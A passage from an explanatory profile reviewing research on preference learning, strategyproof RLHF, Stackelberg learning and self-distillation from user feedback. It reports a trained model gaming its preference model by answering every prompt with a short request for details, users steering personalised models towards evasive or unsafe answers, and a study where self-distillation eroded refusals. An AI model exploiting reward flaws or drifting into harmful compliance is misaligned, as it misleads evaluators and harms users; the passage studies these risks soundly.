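leaving out logarithms and coverage. The √(d/k) part is the cost of using the median instead of the mean, and k√(d/n) is the cost of estimating the weights. The same bound holds if labelers exaggerate in the way just described, because they still report the correct sign for each feature.

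Adding labelers reduces the loss from using the median but increases the loss from estimation error. The two are equal when n = k³, which means 1,000 comparisons per labeler for ten labelers and a million each for 100. These numbers may be too high. The factor k arises because the proof adds up all the labelers' estimation errors, but for any single feature, the median can't move further than the largest individual error. A sharper proof might show that much less data is enough.

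The √(d/k) part has a more serious problem. It assumes that the median approaches the mean as the group grows. Suppose 60% of labelers mildly like short answers, with a weight of 1, and 40% badly need long ones, with a weight of −4. The mean is −1, so long answers give the highest welfare. But the median is 1, however many labelers there are, so the algorithm makes answers as short as possible. The preprint's supporting lemma assumes only that the labelers' weights are independent draws from one distribution without extreme outliers. This example meets that condition, so the lemma needs another assumption, such as weights being spread symmetrically around their mean. Without one, the algorithm does not always approach the best policy as labelers and data increase.

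The box assumption is also strong, because features of text tend to be correlated. A longer answer usually has more detail, and a joke takes up space that could have held a fact. When features trade off, labelers can manipulate even the median. For example, three labelers might judge answers a and b from the table with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1) for humour and detail. The medians are 1 and 1, so a scores 1 and beats b, which scores 0.75. If the first labeler reports (3, 0), the medians become 3 and 1, and b wins by 2.25 to 2. The first labeler gains 0.25, as before.

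The algorithm also needs a record of who made each comparison. A company can keep one for contracted labelers, but chatbot companies can also collect feedback from the public. *Users as Annotators* (2025) deals with ordinary anonymous users, for whom contracts and performance tests are not feasible. One person with many accounts would count as many labelers and could then move the median.

Neither the preprint nor the abstract of the final NeurIPS version reports any experiments, so there is no evidence yet on how the algorithm would perform with a real language model. The paper extends the theory from single responses to sequences of actions. It leaves rewards that aren't weighted sums, restricted sets of policies and alternatives to the Bradley-Terry model to future work.

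### Payments and data cleaning

Another way to discourage lying is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from economics, which charges people for the harm their influence does to others. In the table, labeler 1's lie leaves labeler 2 worse off by 0.5, so labeler 1 would have to pay 0.5 to gain 0.25. Labeler 1 would pay nothing for answering honestly, because answer a is also labeler 2's favourite. Such payments can achieve both honesty and the highest total welfare, but they require the developer to express preferences about text in money. They also reverse the usual arrangement, in which companies pay labelers.

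Labelers may also give bad answers to avoid effort. The median rule gives a labeler who clicks at random to finish early no reason to read the responses. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, models labelers who choose both how hard to work and whether to answer truthfully. Gan also co-authored the strategyproofness paper.

A separate line of work tries to limit the damage from bad labels, whatever caused them. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats wrong labels as rare outliers and estimates them along with the reward. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa et al., 2025) detects probable mislabels. It found many in a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and removing them improved the trained models. Mandal, another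 co-author of the strategyproofness paper, has also worked on corrupted feedback.

These methods handle random mistakes better than strategic lies. A labeler who consistently answers according to false weights doesn't produce outliers, and their answers look just like those of an honest person with unusual tastes. In the table, the liar also supplies half of the data.

### Replies to the paper

Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) give the most direct reply so far in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They leave out preference estimation and ask which rules would be strategyproof if people reported their weights directly. They also assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, but in their model each question has only two answers. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies only when there are at least three, so it doesn't rule out a simple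 majority vote on each question. Votes record only which answer people prefer, so nobody gains by exaggerating. Drawing a person at random for each question and giving the answer they prefer is also strategyproof. A single trained model can match or closely approximate the average results of this lottery.

Their analysis also suggests that ordinary RLHF is less vulnerable to misreporting. A model trained on everyone's pooled labels behaves, on average, as if it answered each question by picking a labeler at random and copying their choice, provided that users ask the same mix of questions as in training. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this becomes strategyproof as labelers' choices become perfectly consistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with a mild preference might choose the answer they prefer only 73% of the time, and could gain influence by choosing it every time. If everybody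 already does that, nobody can exaggerate further. This is compatible with the manipulation examples of Kleine Buening and colleagues, because those involve methods that estimate each labeler's weights separately and then use the size of those weights.

The drawback is again that strong preferences count no more than weak ones. In the worst case, drawing people at random can lose almost all the achievable welfare, because a large majority with weak preferences overrides a few people with very strong ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. They found that it didn't generally arise, and that the random rule lost only a limited share of welfare. In the chatbot data, however, some of the 2,387 people fared worse under the random rule than if the model had chosen answers at random. Some also did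 under ordinary RLHF and under the policy with the highest total welfare.

Wojtowicz and colleagues don't consider misreporting a major issue for today's chatbots, but expect it to matter more as AI makes decisions that people openly compete over. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers, and recommends designing data collection to account for this. The choice of labelers matters even if they are all honest. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, a model trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors does not optimise society's preferences.

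All this work assumes that labelers have stable preferences, which they either reveal or hide. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many answers reflect no real preference. In experiments on two datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Strategyproofness has no clear meaning for a labeler without stable preferences, because such a labeler has no true reward function to report.

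## ETH Zurich, 2025–2026: training language models on preferences and conversations

The paper on strategyproof feedback was purely theoretical. In Zurich, Kleine Buening and his co-authors trained language models, first on comparisons between answers and then on what users write next in a conversation. Both methods rely on a model's ability to improve an answer when asked.

### When majorities go round in a circle

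A group can have circular preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of labelers rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses this problem, known as the Condorcet paradox, to compare three ways of training a model.

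RLHF gives each answer a single reward, so the outcome depends on which comparisons the labelers made. If they compared only A with B and B with C, the Bradley-Terry model sets A's reward 0.69 above B's and B's 0.69 above C's. It then predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, but C actually wins 67% of the time, and the trained model always answers A. If the labelers skip the comparison of A with B instead, the trained model answers B, and if they skip B with C, it answers C.

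Nash learning from human feedback, an earlier alternative, uses no rewards and instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy picks each answer with probability 1/3. The result no longer depends on which pairs the labelers compared, provided the estimated preferences are accurate, but users get an answer at random.

Pásztor and colleagues have two policies take turns instead. The Leader, π, writes an answer y. The Follower, ω, sees it and writes another, y′. If p(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a labeler prefers the Leader's answer, the game is

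max over π of min over ω of E[p(y ≻ y′)],

with a penalty on each policy for drifting from its reference model. With both penalties in place, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

Without the penalties, the Follower in the example responds to A with C, to B with A and to C with B. Each of the Leader's possible answers loses two thirds of the time, so all three are equally good. If the groups instead have shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, A gets 40% of the vote against its strongest rival, B gets 35% and C gets 25%. The Leader therefore always answers A, whereas the Nash policy picks A half the time, B 20% of the time and C 30% of the time.

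The Follower is also useful to a single user who can ask for another answer. Suppose the groups are equal again and the user is from the first one, so they want A. Two draws from the Nash policy include A 56% of the time, and three draws 70%. One answer from the Leader and one from the Follower include A 67% of the time, and a second revision makes it certain, because the Follower moves to the next answer in the cycle each time. The user has to know when to stop, though, because if the Leader starts with A, the Follower replaces it with C, which this user likes least.

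### Training one model for both roles

The training algorithm, StackelbergGDA (GDA stands for "gradient descent ascent"), uses a single language model as both Leader and Follower. The model first answers a prompt as the Leader. It then receives the prompt, its answer and the instruction "Improve the previous answer!", and writes a second answer as the Follower. A separate preference model estimates how likely labelers are to prefer the first answer to the second. Training makes the model more likely to produce first answers that score well against their revisions, and revisions that score well against the first answers. In the main experiments, the Follower's part of the update is weighted five times as heavily as the Leader's, so that the Follower can adapt as the Leader changes.

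For a simplified version with a separate probability for every possible answer, known theory guarantees that the average of all the policies during training approaches the equilibrium. Developers use the final policy, however, and Pásztor and colleagues left open whether that policy does too. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg proved in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) that it does for a similar algorithm in the same simplified setting, but neither guarantee covers neural networks.

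The first experiments used HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 dialogues that people had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Pásztor and colleagues treated the five ratings as five labelers, counted simpler and shorter answers as better, and trained a reward model for each rating. An answer's win rate is the average share of these five models that score it above its rival. When the researchers compared 20 answers to each prompt, they found circular preferences for 57% of prompts.

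The starting models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The baselines were the RLHF algorithm RLOO and the Nash learning algorithm Nash-MD-PG.

| Win rate (%) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO against the starting model | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| Nash-MD-PG against the starting model | 72 | 79 | 80 |
| Leader against the starting model | 73 | 71 | 68 |
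| Follower against the starting model | 80 | 81 | 82 |
| Leader against Nash-MD-PG | 50 | 38 | 36 |
| Follower against Nash-MD-PG | 59 | 51 | 49 |

The Follower clearly beat Nash-MD-PG only at the smallest size, even though it had a first answer to improve on and Nash-MD-PG did not. The Leader fell well behind at the larger sizes. It was still improving when the 3B model's training ended, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

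Training a model to revise answers made it better at revision. The 0.5B Follower's revisions beat the Nash model's answers 60% of the time, while the Nash model's revisions of its own answers won 49% of the time. According to the paper's abstract, this skill transfers across model families, but all the models in the test started from the same Qwen model.

More seriously, no people judged these answers. The win rates come from the same preference model that guided the training, and a language model can exploit that preference model's flaws. With equal weight on the two roles, the 1.5B model reached a win rate of 85% by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details. Two of the five ratings reward short and simple answers, which helps explain the high win rate.

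Formenti and colleagues use the same kind of game to look for such flaws. Their Follower tries to write answers on which five preference models disagree, and their Leader tries to write answers that leave little room for disagreement. After training, 9.6% of the comparisons they generated had both high disagreement and a verdict that another language model judged wrong, up from 4.4%. The researchers haven't yet tested whether extra training on these comparisons makes the preference models more reliable. They trained their Leader only to avoid disagreement, yet it roughly tied with the Leader from Pásztor and colleagues' method, winning 50.7% of comparisons.

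Pásztor and colleagues also trained an 8B model from the open Tülu 3 project, with a 70B model as the judge during training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model compares answers with a reference model's, and the main score corrects for the evaluating model's bias towards long answers. The starting model scored 8.8%, the Leader 35.0% and the Follower 44.6%. The same starting model trained with direct preference optimisation scored 33.4%. Without the length correction, it scored higher than the Follower, at 40.2% against 34.5%.

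The Follower did worse on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as word limits. It scored 61.9%, against 71.7% for the Leader and 67.5% for the starting model. The starting model also dropped, to 59.9%, when the authors used it to revise answers. They suggest the longer prompt may be the cause.

### Learning from the user's next message

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues train models directly on chatbot users' reactions to answers. Preference data usually requires someone to compare answers, but users already give these reactions in their next messages when they point out mistakes, repeat instructions or ask for a different tone.

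Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's next message. The model computes the probability of each token of y twice, once from x alone and once with o added to the prompt as a hint about what the user wants. It doesn't write a new answer. The training signal for the token in position i is

A(i) = log π(y(i) | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(y(i) | x, earlier tokens).

Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely.

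In the paper's example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to the question "Is water wet?" The model writes "YES," and goes on to say in a full sentence that water is wet. The user complains that they wanted only YES or NO. If the comma had a probability of 0.5 without the complaint in the prompt and 0.05 with it, its training signal would be log 0.05 − log 0.5 ≈ −2.3. Training would then make the comma less likely, leaving more probability for stopping after "YES".

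This method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own behaviour when it has extra information. It builds on *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which Kleine Buening wrote with Hübotter, Krause and eight others. That paper used feedback such as the output of running code. *Publications and Preprints* also lists *MAVRL* (2026), a paper on learning reward functions from several types of feedback, with Kleine Buening as last author.

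Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why SDPO should serve users. They assume that users choose messages according to a hidden reward and that the model responds to new information by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. The average signal for a whole answer then equals the user's reward for it minus a correction term, and they interpret training as implicitly maximising the reward. But the correction term differs between answers. If a user liked one answer more than another by the same amount whatever they wrote next, the correction term would cancel that difference. So even under these assumptions, the method need not favour the answers users like best.

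### Results on real conversations

The main test used WildFeedback, a selection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in which users had reacted to the answers. About 14,000 conversations contained a follow-up message, which gave around 50,000 interactions. Since other models had written these answers, the model being trained rescored their text instead of its own. This only approximates the method described above.

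The table shows scores before and after training. ArenaHard uses a language model to judge responses to difficult requests, including maths and coding tasks. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
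| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, uncurated data | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Most of the gains are small. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so Qwen3-8B's gain of 1.1 points is roughly six more correct answers. The authors give no error margins for these scores. The largest gain, Qwen3-4B's 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, came with a loss on hard prompts. The authors also used Qwen3-4B to choose the learning rate for all the models, which may have favoured it.

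The last row shows the results of replacing WildFeedback with the same number of conversations drawn at random from WildChat, the larger collection it came from. The gains shrank and the hard-prompt score fell slightly, but no score dropped sharply. Useful feedback therefore matters, though developers may not need to filter conversations carefully.

Training Qwen3-4B to imitate GPT's answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement doesn't come from copying them. The signals for individual tokens were strongly negative for words such as "Hey" and "Quick" after a request to rewrite an email in a formal tone. When the next message was an unrelated sum, the signals were close to zero. A training run with follow-ups shuffled between conversations would have been a stronger test of whether the users' messages caused the gains.

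The form of the feedback can matter too. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared two kinds of hint for training a small model on maths problems. The model got 35.8% of answers right when trained with comments on each step of its own solution, and 30.6% when trained with a complete reference solution. Training with the reference solution also penalised correct steps that were worded differently. The test had only 30 problems, and the figures are each method's best result during training. But if the same holds for chat, a user who points to a specific mistake would teach a model more precisely than one who pastes in a better answer.

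### Adapting to one person

SDPO can also adapt a model to an individual. In the first test, Qwen3-4B summarised posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. After 50 interactions, its summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. This matched or exceeded the original model's performance when its prompt described the user's tastes. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences, including a dislike of filler praise, one after another without losing the earlier ones.

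Language models played all of these users, and the same models judged the results. The simulated users were instructed to react briefly, and only to how well an answer matched their tastes. The judges were instructed to ignore factual accuracy. Real people give less consistent feedback and often just leave. The tests show that the method can pick up a clear stylistic preference quickly, but they don't show how well it would work with real users or whether the answers stay accurate.

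### Users who teach a model bad habits

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' reactions can reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking answers. Without safeguards, people could steer a continually personalised model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour. SDPO is largely unaffected by irrelevant messages, but it "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". A user who keeps objecting to refusals provides the same kind of signal as one who keeps objecting to long answers. SDPO also lacks a safeguard like the strategyproofness paper's median rule, which limits one person's influence.

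The six authors suggest that developers could add principles to the rescoring prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback. They also call for transparency, consent and governance in the use of conversation data. They didn't test such principles or simulate a hostile user, and none of their benchmarks measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) used a similar set-up with simulated users who accepted and praised the model's refusals. After repeated rounds of self-distillation, the model nevertheless complied with many more harmful requests, including ones outside its training data. The training prompts in this test were harmful requests. In related experiments, specially selected harmless prompts also had this effect, but randomly chosen ones did not.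 The findings give developers a reason to repeat safety tests when training on conversations, even if the feedback looks harmless, but they don't show that training on ordinary conversations makes models unsafe.

### Public statements on alignment

Before moving to Zurich, Kleine Buening called for combining reinforcement learning with mechanism design to align people's incentives proactively, rather than only making algorithms robust to manipulation. He made this argument in the abstract for a talk at the University of Chicago in December 2024. The slides, *Strategic Interactive Decision-Making* (2024), quote the economist W. Brian Arthur's line "Any system that can be gamed will be gamed" alongside Murphy's law.

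He also co-organised two workshops at ICML. The seven organisers of the first, *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment* (2024), described aligning AI with human intentions and values as "one of the main barriers" to using it safely and ethically. They criticised current approaches for relying on "highly questionable assumptions" about feedback, such as that people are rational and all alike. The six organisers of the *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* (2025) wanted behavioural scientists to help develop more realistic models. In a May 2025 post announcing it, Kleine Buening's key questions included how to learn from synthetic feedback and how to ensure alignment when the model of human feedback is wrong. None of these statements addresses catastrophic risks from AI.
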